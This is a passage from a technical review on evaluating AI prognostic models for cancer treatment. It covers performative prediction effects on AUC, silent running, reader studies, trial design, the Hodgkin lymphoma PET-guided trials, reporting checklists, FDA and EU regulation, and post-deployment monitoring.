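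The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the treatment, the outcome and the model's feature each have two possible values. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and now treats one group but not the other. The mix of patients stays the same. Then, if doctors reserve treatment for patients with good forecasts, and the treatment doesn't worsen the outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall. This is true whether the AUC was initially high or low, so a good external validation gives no protection.

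A change in the AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on who had treatment before and who gets it now:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with good forecasts | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with poor forecasts | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with poor forecasts | No one | Harm | Benefit |

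For instance, if the hospital went from treating no one to giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, the number of survivors would rise from 100 to 120, but the model's AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Withdrawing the model because of that fall would lead to more deaths.

The model's calibration also changes. In the harmful case, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive once they no longer receive radiotherapy. If the hospital then recalibrated the model, the forecast would become correct, but these patients would look even less worth treating.

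Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have changed the outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions, but it could still help patients by sparing them the side effects of a treatment that would not have improved their survival.

In simulations, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were moderate. The researchers cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer as a real case in which doctors treat patients with poor forecasts less aggressively, though they do not show that these scores have done harm. They leave to future work continuous scores and hospitals that already treated some patients and not others. Most cancer care already involves such mixed treatment, so a hospital can't just look up its own case in the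 table, but the argument still shows that accuracy after deployment is not evidence of benefit.

A serial model could cause this kind of harm with checkpoint inhibitors. If doctors stop the drug after a poor score, some patients with pseudoprogression will lose a treatment that was working. Their cancer may then grow, which would make the model's prediction look correct in the records.

### Silent running and reader studies

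Researchers can test a model on new patients without risk by running it silently. The model processes scans as they arrive, but doctors don't see its output. Since nobody acts on the predictions, they can't become self-fulfilling, and researchers can measure how accurate and well calibrated the model is under current care.

Silent running can also reveal practical problems that are absent from a curated research dataset. The archive may send the wrong contrast phase, the first scan may be at another hospital, or the score may arrive after the patient's appointment. Developers should report every patient affected. If the model produces no usable score for 20 of 100 patients, its AUC in the other 80 overstates its usefulness in the clinic.

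A reader study tests whether doctors predict better with a model than without it. The doctors usually assess stored cases both with and without the model, often several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Tang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *BC-SMART*, did a reader study of a model that predicts pCR in breast cancer. The model combines MRI, biopsy slides and clinical data from before treatment, so it is not a serial model. They developed and tested it on past records of 705 women from four institutions, and its AUC was 0.90 in both the internal and external test groups. Junior and senior teams performed better and felt more confident when they used it through a prototype website.

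More confidence helps only when the team is right. Suppose a team working alone predicts 75 of 100 cases correctly. With a model, it corrects 11 wrong answers but changes four right answers to wrong ones, for a new total of 82. The four new errors may be harder to catch if the team is surer of its answers. A reader study should therefore report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

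Agreement between readers is a weaker measure, because two readers who follow the same wrong prediction will agree. *Radiomics for the Prediction of Pathological Complete Response to Neoadjuvant Chemoradiation* examined how consistently readers assessed rectal cancer with and without a model's help.

Patients' treatment does not change in a reader study. A team that correctly predicts that a woman will not have a pCR still does not know whether another regimen would work better for her.

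### RAPIDS and observational validation

In an observational validation, researchers enrol new patients, record the model's predictions and compare them with the patients' outcomes under ordinary care. *Development and validation of a radiopathomics model to predict pathological complete response* (2022) did this for RAPIDS, a rectal cancer model. RAPIDS does not use serial scans, because its MRI and biopsy slides all come from before chemotherapy and radiation.

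| Patients | Number | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Training, past records | 303 | 0.87 (0.83–0.91) |
| First external test, past records | 480 | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| Second external test, past records | 150 | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) |
| Prospective test, enrolled in 2020 | 100 | 0.81 (0.72–0.91) |

The lower prospective AUC could be due to chance, and 0.81 is still a good result. But only 51% of the patients RAPIDS predicted would have a pCR had one (interval 31% to 71%). If all the patients with this prediction had skipped surgery because of it, about half would have been left with a tumour.

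Doctors normally decide whether a patient can skip surgery after treatment, not before it. According to *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification*, a review of colorectal cancer models, the decision depends on a clinical complete response, which doctors assess after treatment without removing the tissue. Nobody has clinically evaluated the cut-offs at which a pre-treatment score should lead to stronger treatment, weaker treatment or surveillance. The review found no study in which model-guided response assessment improved the choice of treatment, the safety of avoiding surgery or patients' outcomes.

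"Prospective" therefore refers to when researchers collected the data, not to whether the model affected anyone's care. The same applies to Cheng and colleagues' test of a pancreatic cancer model on patients enrolled in 2025.

### Randomising a model-guided strategy

To find out whether a model helps patients, researchers have to compare care with and without it. The most direct design randomises every patient to usual care or model-guided care. This design measures the overall effect, including harm from wrong predictions, but many patients would receive the same treatment in either group.

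Suppose a model changes the treatment of one patient in five and raises one-year survival among those patients from 50% to 60%. Survival across all patients then rises by only 2 percentage points. If overall survival is about 60%, a trial that randomises all patients needs roughly 18,600 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Researchers could instead run the model on everyone and randomise only the patients whose treatment it would change. That trial would need about 770 patients, though researchers would have to screen about 3,850 to find them.

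Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some doctors or other caregivers have access to the model and others do not. This design prevents a doctor from applying what they learned from the model to patients in the usual-care group. Because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, cluster trials need more patients than trials that randomise individual patients.

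In a trial of treatment guided by a deep network, if control patients continue the same treatment regardless of their scans, a good result may mean only that adapting treatment to tumour shrinkage works. To show that the network is necessary, the trial would have to compare it with a rule based on tumour size.

A limited search in December 2026 found no registered or completed trial in which a deep network's analysis of serial scans changed patients' treatment. The search did not cover the trial registries systematically, so such a trial may exist. For cancer AI in general, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* counted only 50 completed US trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in a search covering 2015 to 2025. Of these, 33 tested an intervention, and eight of those 33 had posted results.

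### Simpler serial measurements that already change treatment

Researchers have tested treatment rules based on serial MRI, but the rules use measured tumour volume. In the breast cancer trial I-SPY2, they wanted to identify women who had already reached a pCR and could have surgery without a final course of chemotherapy containing an anthracycline, a particularly toxic type of drug. They developed the volume models on earlier trial data and then tested them prospectively alongside a needle biopsy (*Reduction of anthracycline use with a combined imaging and pathology prediction model*). According to *MRI-Based Model for Personalizing Neoadjuvant Treatment in Breast Cancer* (2025), the results informed recommendations to operate early.

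A later version of the trial divides drug treatment into three blocks. According to MLO's *Precision breast cancer trial shows improved treatment by tumor subtype*, patients first receive an experimental drug, then chemotherapy suited to their subtype, and finally the anthracycline combination. After each block, the change in MRI volume and a biopsy guide the next step, which can be early surgery. The trial randomizes which experimental drug patients receive first, but not whether they follow the MRI rule, so comparing the drugs can't isolate the rule's effect.

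A similar example in rectal cancer is THUNDER-2, a trial that adjusts the radiation dose. At the tenth radiation session, doctors calculate the Early Regression Index from the change in tumour volume on MRI. According to TrialX's *THeragnostic Utilities for Neoplastic DisEases of the Rectum by MRI Guided Radiotherapy*, patients with an index below 13.1 continue as planned, and those above it receive a higher dose.

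The team's abstract in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) reports that the index had strong predictive value and calls for validation at more hospitals. But under this rule every poor responder gets the higher dose, so the trial has no poor responders on the standard dose for comparison and cannot show how much the increase helped.

### What proof looks like: PET in Hodgkin lymphoma

Trials in Hodgkin lymphoma provide much stronger evidence that an early scan can guide treatment. The scan is an FDG PET after two cycles of chemotherapy, and people read it without a deep network. Most patients live for many years, so it is important to avoid unnecessary chemotherapy.

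The RATHL trial enrolled 1,203 eligible adults with advanced disease in seven countries between 2008 and 2012. All were due to have two cycles of ABVD, a standard four-drug combination, followed by a PET-CT scan. Two readers who did not know the patient's condition scored the remaining tracer uptake from 1 to 5 by comparing it with uptake in the blood and liver. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as negative, and 937 of the 1,119 patients with a valid scan (84%) had a negative result.

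The researchers then randomised 935 of these patients to continue ABVD or to stop one of its drugs, bleomycin, which can damage the lungs. This non-inferiority trial was designed to rule out a loss in three-year progression-free survival larger than a limit set in advance, 5 percentage points. The rate was 85.7% with bleomycin and 84.4% without it. The estimated loss, calculated from the hazard ratio, was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from −3.2 to 5.3, so the trial narrowly missed its target. With longer follow-up, the interval narrowed to −3.0 to 4.7, which met the target. Severe lung or airway problems affected 3% of patients who continued bleomycin and 1% of those who stopped.

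RATHL also shows how retrospective results can mislead. The researchers planned the trial around an earlier series, which had suggested that about 95% of PET-negative patients would remain free of progression, but in the trial it was about 85%. In the same series, only 13% of PET-positive patients who stayed on ABVD were free of progression at two years. In RATHL, the researchers switched 172 PET-positive patients to BEACOPP, a stronger regimen, and 67.5% were free of progression at three years. But it is unclear how much the switch helped, because later estimates for PET-positive patients who stayed on ABVD were much higher than 13%, and RATHL did not randomise the PET-positive patients.

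The German-led HD18 trial started everyone on the stronger regimen and tested whether PET-negative patients could stop early. Borchmann, Goergen and colleagues report the results in *PET-guided treatment in patients with advanced-stage Hodgkin's lymphoma (HD18)*. They randomised 1,005 PET-negative patients to four cycles in total or to the standard six or eight. Five-year progression-free survival was 92.2% with four cycles and 90.8% with more. The confidence interval for the 1.4-point difference ran from −2.7 to 5.4, which ruled out the 6-point loss the researchers had set as their limit. Severe infections affected 8% of patients in the four-cycle group and 15% in the longer group, and organ damage affected 8% and 18%. Six patients died from treatment in the longer group and none in the four-cycle group.

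HD18 also tested stronger treatment for PET-positive patients. Adding the antibody rituximab did not improve five-year progression-free survival, which was 88.1% with it and 89.7% without it. A scan that identifies patients with a worse response doesn't show which extra treatment would improve their outcome.

A third trial, HD16, shows why a scan's ability to predict outcome is not enough to justify less treatment. *Follow-up of the GHSG HD16 trial of PET-guided treatment* (2024) covers 1,150 people with early-stage disease and a favourable outlook. Among those assigned to standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, five-year progression-free survival was 94.0% for PET-negative patients and 90.3% for PET-positive ones. The scan was therefore prognostic, but PET-negative patients did worse without radiotherapy.

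| Trial | Treatment omitted after a negative PET | Progression-free with it | Progression-free without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATHL | Bleomycin | 85.7% at 3 years | 84.4% |
| HD18 | Two to four cycles of chemotherapy | 90.8% at 5 years | 92.2% |
| HD16 | Radiotherapy | 94.2% at 5 years | 86.7% |

In HD16, about one more patient progressed or died within five years for every 13 who skipped radiotherapy. Overall survival was above 98% in both groups, so some patients might accept that risk to avoid radiation. The researchers still recommend radiotherapy whatever the PET result. *Long-term follow-up of the response-adapted intergroup* describes a similar increase in relapses in the H10 trial. In the same trial, PET-positive patients who switched from ABVD to the stronger regimen had better five-year progression-free survival, which is evidence for intensifying treatment in that group.

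HD18 did not give PET-positive patients the shorter course, so it cannot show that they needed the longer one. The AHL2011 trial tested the strategy as a whole. According to The ASCO Post's *PET-Based De-escalation Strategy for Previously Untreated Advanced Hodgkin Lymphoma*, the trial randomised 823 patients to standard treatment or a PET-guided reduction, and progression-free and overall survival remained similar in the two groups over the long term.

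### Are these trials too slow for changing models?

RATHL started in 2008 and published its main result in 2016. A developer could replace a network many times in eight years, so a trial might end with good evidence about a model no longer in use. Treatments change too. ecancer's *Longer-term data from SWOG S1826 trial confirm nivolumab-AVD benefit in Hodgkin lymphoma* reports that a newer combination containing the checkpoint inhibitor nivolumab reduced progression and death compared with another recent regimen. A PET rule tested with older chemotherapy may not work with nivolumab, because immune inflammation can also increase FDG uptake.

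Trials in Hodgkin lymphoma are unusually slow because most patients do well and researchers must wait for the few who relapse. The pancreatic cancer patients that Cheng and colleagues studied often progressed within months, so a trial in that disease could record enough events much sooner. The design of networks for serial scans has also changed little, judging by the lung cancer model of 2019 and the pancreatic model of 2026, which were nearly the same.

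Researchers can also amend a trial while it is running, as they did halfway through HD18, when the standard treatment changed from eight cycles to six. *PET-guided eBEACOPP treatment of advanced-stage Hodgkin lymphoma (HD18)* (Kreissl, Keller and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 402 PET-negative patients randomised after that change. Five-year progression-free survival was 91.0% with four cycles and 90.9% with six. Because the updated comparison included fewer patients, the interval for the difference, from −5.9 to 6.2 points, only just excluded a 6-point loss.

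Another proposal, in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book, is a trial designed from the start to adjust radiation doses in rectal cancer using the Early Regression Index. The trial would use Bayesian methods to update its estimates as results arrive, and it could stop once the answer is clear enough. So far the researchers have only simulated it.

Earlier endpoints such as pCR would also save time, but they bring back the surrogate problem. Sako and colleagues have simulated using their serial CT score to detect a drug's effect sooner. The score would not work as the endpoint in a trial of whether doctors should follow it, because it would be used both to guide treatment and to measure the result.

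Developers can handle software updates by using one version throughout the trial and running newer versions on the same patients without showing clinicians the results. If a new version gives the same recommendation for 95% of them, the trial's evidence still applies to those patients. The other 5% need separate study, especially if the update would withhold treatment from them. A major redesign, or a new drug that changes how tumours look on scans, would need a new trial.

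## Reporting standards and regulatory approval

Most hospitals will never run their own trial of a serial model, so they have to judge it from the developers' papers, which should follow a reporting standard, and from a regulator's decision to let a company sell it. Neither the reporting standards nor regulatory approval requires proof that patients benefit, so a model could meet every checklist and be sold without a trial like those in Hodgkin lymphoma.

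### A checklist for each stage

Researchers have written checklists for each stage of a model's life, from the first retrospective test to a randomised trial.

| Instrument | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing or testing a prediction model | 27 items, including patients, treatments, outcome, missing data, sample size and access to code |
| CLAIM 2024 | Any AI study of medical images | 44 items, including image preparation, the source of the labels and how developers split the data |
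| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging a finished study | 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small-scale use in patient care | 17 AI-specific items, including errors, safety and how doctors used the output |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Planning a trial | 15 additions to the standard checklist for trial protocols |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reporting a trial | 14 additions to the standard checklist for trial results |

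For the pancreatic cancer model of Cheng and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM apply to reports of tests on past patients. If a few oncologists then began to see the model's alarms, the report on that stage would follow DECIDE-AI. A randomised trial would need to follow SPIRIT-AI in its protocol, before the first patient enrolled, and CONSORT-AI when reporting its results.

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study's methods were sound, while the other five help authors describe what they did. Cui and colleagues used it with TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM to appraise studies of imaging AI in immunotherapy.

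### What serial studies need to report

Some standard items matter more for serial scans than for single ones. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to state when they measured each predictor and over what period they predicted the outcome. Readers can then work out the landmark time and check whether survival was counted from there or from the start of treatment. PROBAST+AI has reviewers check that every predictor would be available when a doctor used the model. CLAIM requires authors to say whether they split the data by image, by patient or by hospital. This helps readers spot the most common leak in serial datasets, where scans from the same patient are in both the training and test sets. TRIPOD+AI also covers the treatments patients received, which may have changed between scans.

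None of the six has a dedicated item for several problems that arise only with a series:

- how many patients had the first scan but died, progressed or dropped out before the landmark
- whether each follow-up scan was routine or a response to new symptoms
- how many patients changed scanner or contrast phase between visits
- how often the software matched the wrong tumours across dates
- how well the latest scan alone, or the change in tumour size, would have predicted the outcome
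- whether doctors saw the model's earlier predictions before the next scan

General reporting items only partly address some of these issues. Suppose a paper reports that half of its 400 scans came from scanner A and half from scanner B. If 100 patients had both of their scans on A and another 100 had both on B, this does little harm. The paper's description of its scanners would be the same if all 200 patients had their first scan on A and their second on B, but then nobody could separate the effect of treatment from the change of scanner.

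Cui and colleagues want researchers studying hyperprogression to publish the permitted scan dates, the rules for choosing tumours, the growth formula, the pattern of missing data and the agreement between readers. Most of these items would suit any study of serial scans.

### How well researchers follow the checklists

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies that used machine learning to predict cancer outcomes. On average, the studies reported 41% of the items in the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist. In a 2022 companion paper, the team judged 84% of the models developed in these studies to be at high risk of bias. Both audits used older versions of the checklists, so they can't show whether TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI have improved reporting or reduced bias.

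Reporting is better in trials. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) checked 65 randomised trials of medical AI against the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. The median trial met 90% of the items, although only ten trial reports mentioned using the checklist. Authors often left out the version of the algorithm, and without it a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial.

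A paper can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist and still describe a bad model. Panaite and colleagues disclosed that they had used their test patients to choose between breast MRI models, but the resulting AUC was still optimistic. A paper could also list every scanner, exclusion and missing scan, and publish its code, yet present a model that only measures tumour volume. Journals should insist on good reporting because it lets readers discover such faults.

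### The three US routes

In the United States, software that analyses medical images to guide a patient's care is a medical device, and a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. There are three main routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate |
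| De Novo classification | No similar device exists and the risk is low to moderate | General rules plus special requirements for this type of device give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The device belongs to the highest-risk class | The device's own evidence, usually from clinical studies, shows that it is safe and effective |

The evidence for a 510(k) depends on what the manufacturer claims the software does. Innolitics' *InferCare RECIST* (2026) reproduces the FDA's summary for a program that measures tumours on CT scans from different dates and produces a RECIST report. Its predicate was a 2016 Philips program that did the same job without AI. The company tested how well the new software outlined tumours in 102 cases and how well it matched 212 targets between scans, but did no clinical study. The software matched 211 targets correctly, and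 its average error in tumour diameter ranged from 3.2% in the lung to 5.3% in lymph nodes.

That is reasonable evidence for a measuring tool whose results a doctor must confirm. There is less evidence for difficult cases, because only seven of the 212 targets had disappeared by the second scan. The software got all seven right, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%.

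TRAQinform IQ, which measures how each tumour changes between PET/CT scans, was also tested clinically. According to the FDA summary on Innolitics, oncologists classified progression in 103 patients with and without the software's report, and the report prompted a second look at 32 of them. An expert panel agreed with the software's classification of the highlighted areas 63% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of change. In line with these results, the label states that the software has not been established for determining progression unless a multidisciplinary review is also done, and it rules out treatment recommendations.

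### What the FDA has required of prognostic software

Software that predicts an outcome needs stronger evidence, and the FDA has set out its expectations most clearly for software that analyses microscope slides rather than scans. In July 2025, after a review of about eight months, it granted De Novo classification to ArteraAI Prostate, which uses biopsy images to estimate a man's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer (FDA, 2025). Makers of similar products must now test them on patients who supplied no development data and who represent the patients the product is intended for, analyse relevant subgroups, and show that repeated runs give consistent results. The label must also describe situations in which the software may fail.

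These requirements would catch many of the faults in serial imaging studies, but they cover only accuracy. A company doesn't have to show that doctors make better decisions with the score, or that patients live longer.

A De Novo decision also creates a new class of device. The FDA explained when it authorised Paige Prostate, another program for reading slides, that later products of the same type can use the 510(k) route. Artera used that route within a year. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast lists the prostate product as its predicate, although the breast product examines a different cancer and uses tissue from surgery instead of a needle biopsy. Artera still had to supply new clinical evidence. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that the main validation included 1,271 patients from three US sites, and stresses that the test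 is prognostic and is not cleared for claims about which treatment will work better.

The closest radiology product is TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared in October 2026. It uses MRI, pathology and clinical data to estimate the five- and ten-year chance of survival without recurrence in the most common type of early breast cancer. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) describes a retrospective test on 2,138 patients. At five years, 95.5% of the low-risk group and 89.6% of the high-risk group were alive without recurrence. The hazard ratio was 2.81, or 2.18 (1.35 to 3.52) after adjustment for clinical factors, so the score probably adds to what doctors already know.

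It would miss many recurrences, though. The low-risk group was more than five times as large as the high-risk group, and at those rates it had about 70% of the events in the first five years. The product also reports three risk categories, while the published comparison used two, and its description doesn't suggest that it compares scans over time.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. Companies have usually taken it for companion diagnostics, the tests that a drug's label requires before treatment. A model that reads serial scans might need it if its output alone determined whether a patient stayed on a drug, since a false alarm could end an effective treatment. A company can avoid this route by claiming only that the model's score informs a doctor's judgment, as the makers of the cleared prognostic products do.

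### Serial CTRS and the Breakthrough designation

Serial CTRS, the lung cancer score that outperformed RECIST in retrospective data, received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in February 2025. Ryan (2025) reports in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation to Serial CTRS AI Model for NSCLC* that the score is intended to sort patients into groups at high and low risk of death.

The FDA gives this designation to devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening disease. The company gets more contact with reviewers while it gathers evidence, and the FDA gives its application priority. The company must still complete one of the three routes before it can sell the device, and the FDA may reject the application.

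Some coverage blurred the difference between Breakthrough Device Designation and approval. AuntMinnie's article was headlined *Onc.AI gets FDA nod for Serial CT Response Score AI model*, but its text reports only the designation. In *Onc.AI's lung cancer analysis tool gets FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, Dunne wrote that the agency had given the tool "its nod of approval". The company's release, *Onc.AI Awarded FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Serial CT Response Score* (2025), was worded more carefully. It quoted an oncologist working with Onc.AI who looked forward to seeing the technology "enter the clinic", so it was evidently not yet in clinical use.

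A limited search in December 2026 found no later clearance of Serial CTRS, and no clearance of any other product that predicts treatment response from serial scans. The search did not include looking up Onc.AI in the FDA's device database, so it may have missed a recent decision. The cleared products it found either measure change between scans, as InferCare RECIST and TRAQinform IQ do, or predict an outcome without comparing scans from different dates, as TumorSight Risk does.

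Hospitals can use software in research that regulators have not cleared. A Florida cancer centre, for example, is using Raidium's tool for RECIST measurements across visits in research while the company seeks clearance (AuntMinnie, *Raidium launches AI-native oncology imaging platform*).

### Changing a model after clearance

A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new 510(k). Filing one each time would be slow for companies that retrain their software every year, so the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan states which changes the company intends to make, how it will test each one, and what result the new version must achieve. The company can then release changes that fit the plan without submitting another application.

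Change plans so far vary in scope. ArteraAI Prostate's plan covers only additional slide scanners. The plan for GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines organs for radiotherapy, should help the company extend its models to more parts of the body and other kinds of scan, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to GE HealthCare's AI-Enabled Auto-Contouring Software* (2026). In June 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a final order that placed machine learning software in class II (moderate risk) if it takes measurements from radiology images and has a change plan.

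Such plans suit models that measure better than models that predict. A company can test a new outlining model on a few hundred stored scans in a day. To test a model that predicts one-year survival, it needs patients whose outcomes are already known, and their treatment may be out of date. The test also has to be large. Suppose a plan allows an update only if the AUC falls by no more than 0.02. In the earlier example with 200 patients, the interval around the difference between two AUCs extended 0.04 in each direction, so a test of that size would be too small to enforce the rule. Testing about 800 patients would halve the interval, though fewer might be enough if the old and new versions gave very similar scores.

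A plan for updating a serial model should also specify how to handle patients who are partway through treatment. If a hospital installs an update between a patient's second and third scans, a rise in the score may come from the new software. The safest course is to run the new version on the earlier scans before comparing scores.

### Europe: medical device rules and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm a wrong decision could do. Such software is at least class IIa. It rises to class IIb if the error could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A model that might lead an oncologist to stop a cancer drug could plausibly belong in either of the higher classes, depending on its maker's stated purpose.

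In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The maker has to show that the measurement relates to the disease, that the software calculates it reliably, and that the result is accurate in the intended patients. The maker must also keep collecting clinical data after launch. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can avoid the CE mark if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

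The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Makers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep logs, design for human oversight, and monitor performance after launch. Hospitals that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them. Like the FDA, the Act lets makers specify future changes in advance, so those changes don't require a new assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that screen job applicants. The amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent assessment under EU product law, including medical devices. A serial response predictor therefore has until August 2028 to comply with these duties, but it has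 to meet the medical device rules now.

### Local acceptance testing

Clearance and the CE mark apply to a product in general, but a hospital needs to know whether the product works on its own scans. Before running the model silently on new patients, staff can test it on stored cases with known results. They can send the same series twice to confirm that the score doesn't change, or include a patient whose first scan came from another hospital. They can also swap the dates of two scans of a tumour that clearly shrank. If the score stays the same, the model isn't using the order of the series.

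After a short run of 60 series with no failures, the software's true failure rate could still be about 5%, or one patient in 20. The hospital should also decide beforehand what would make it reject the product, such as a calibration error above a set limit, because a team that has already paid for software has a motive to excuse poor results.

### Monitoring after launch

Inputs and scores give the earliest warning of trouble because they are available at once. Suppose a model normally flags 20% of patients and a hospital scores 50 a month. It should flag about 10, but chance alone will often produce anything from 5 to 15. If a new scanner raises the rate to 30%, the monthly count rises to about 15, which could still be due to chance. Over six months, however, the model would flag about 90 patients instead of 60, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 74. Staff can find the cause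 sooner if they record the scanner, protocol and software version with every score.

Outcomes arrive later, and they are harder to interpret because doctors act on the predictions. As the radiotherapy example showed, a model's AUC can rise when the model does harm and fall when it helps. If a hospital recalibrates a helpful model in response to such a fall, it can undo the benefit.

Suppose a model flags 50 of 200 patients. If doctors ignored the flags, 30 of the 50 would progress within six months, as would 15 of the other 150. Instead, the doctors switch all 50 to a different drug, which halves those patients' rate of progression.

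| | Nobody acts on the alarms | Doctors switch flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who progress | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Other patients who progress | 15 of 150 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| AUC of the alarm | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The alarms prevented 15 progressions, but every measure of accuracy got worse. Recalibration would lower the predicted risk of flagged patients to 30%. Doctors who switch drugs only when predicted risk exceeds 40% would then stop switching these patients, and their progression rate would return to 60%.

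If a serial model runs at every visit and its prediction after the second scan prompts a change of drug, that change affects what the third scan shows. The model's later predictions are then for patients taking a different drug from most of the training patients. A model retrained on these patients would also learn from scans that its own earlier predictions had influenced.

Hospitals should record each score, whether the doctor saw it, and what the doctor did next. Measuring accuracy only in patients whose doctors ignored the alarm would bias the estimate, because doctors tend to ignore it when a patient looks well. Those patients will progress less often than other flagged patients would have if their doctors had also ignored the alarm.

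A better method is to hide the score for a random sample of patients, which is acceptable as long as nobody has shown that using it helps. The feedback doesn't affect accuracy in that sample, and comparing its outcomes with everyone else's shows whether using the model helps patients. However, hiding the score for one patient in ten would give this hospital only 20 such patients and four or five progressions a year, so several hospitals would need to pool their results.
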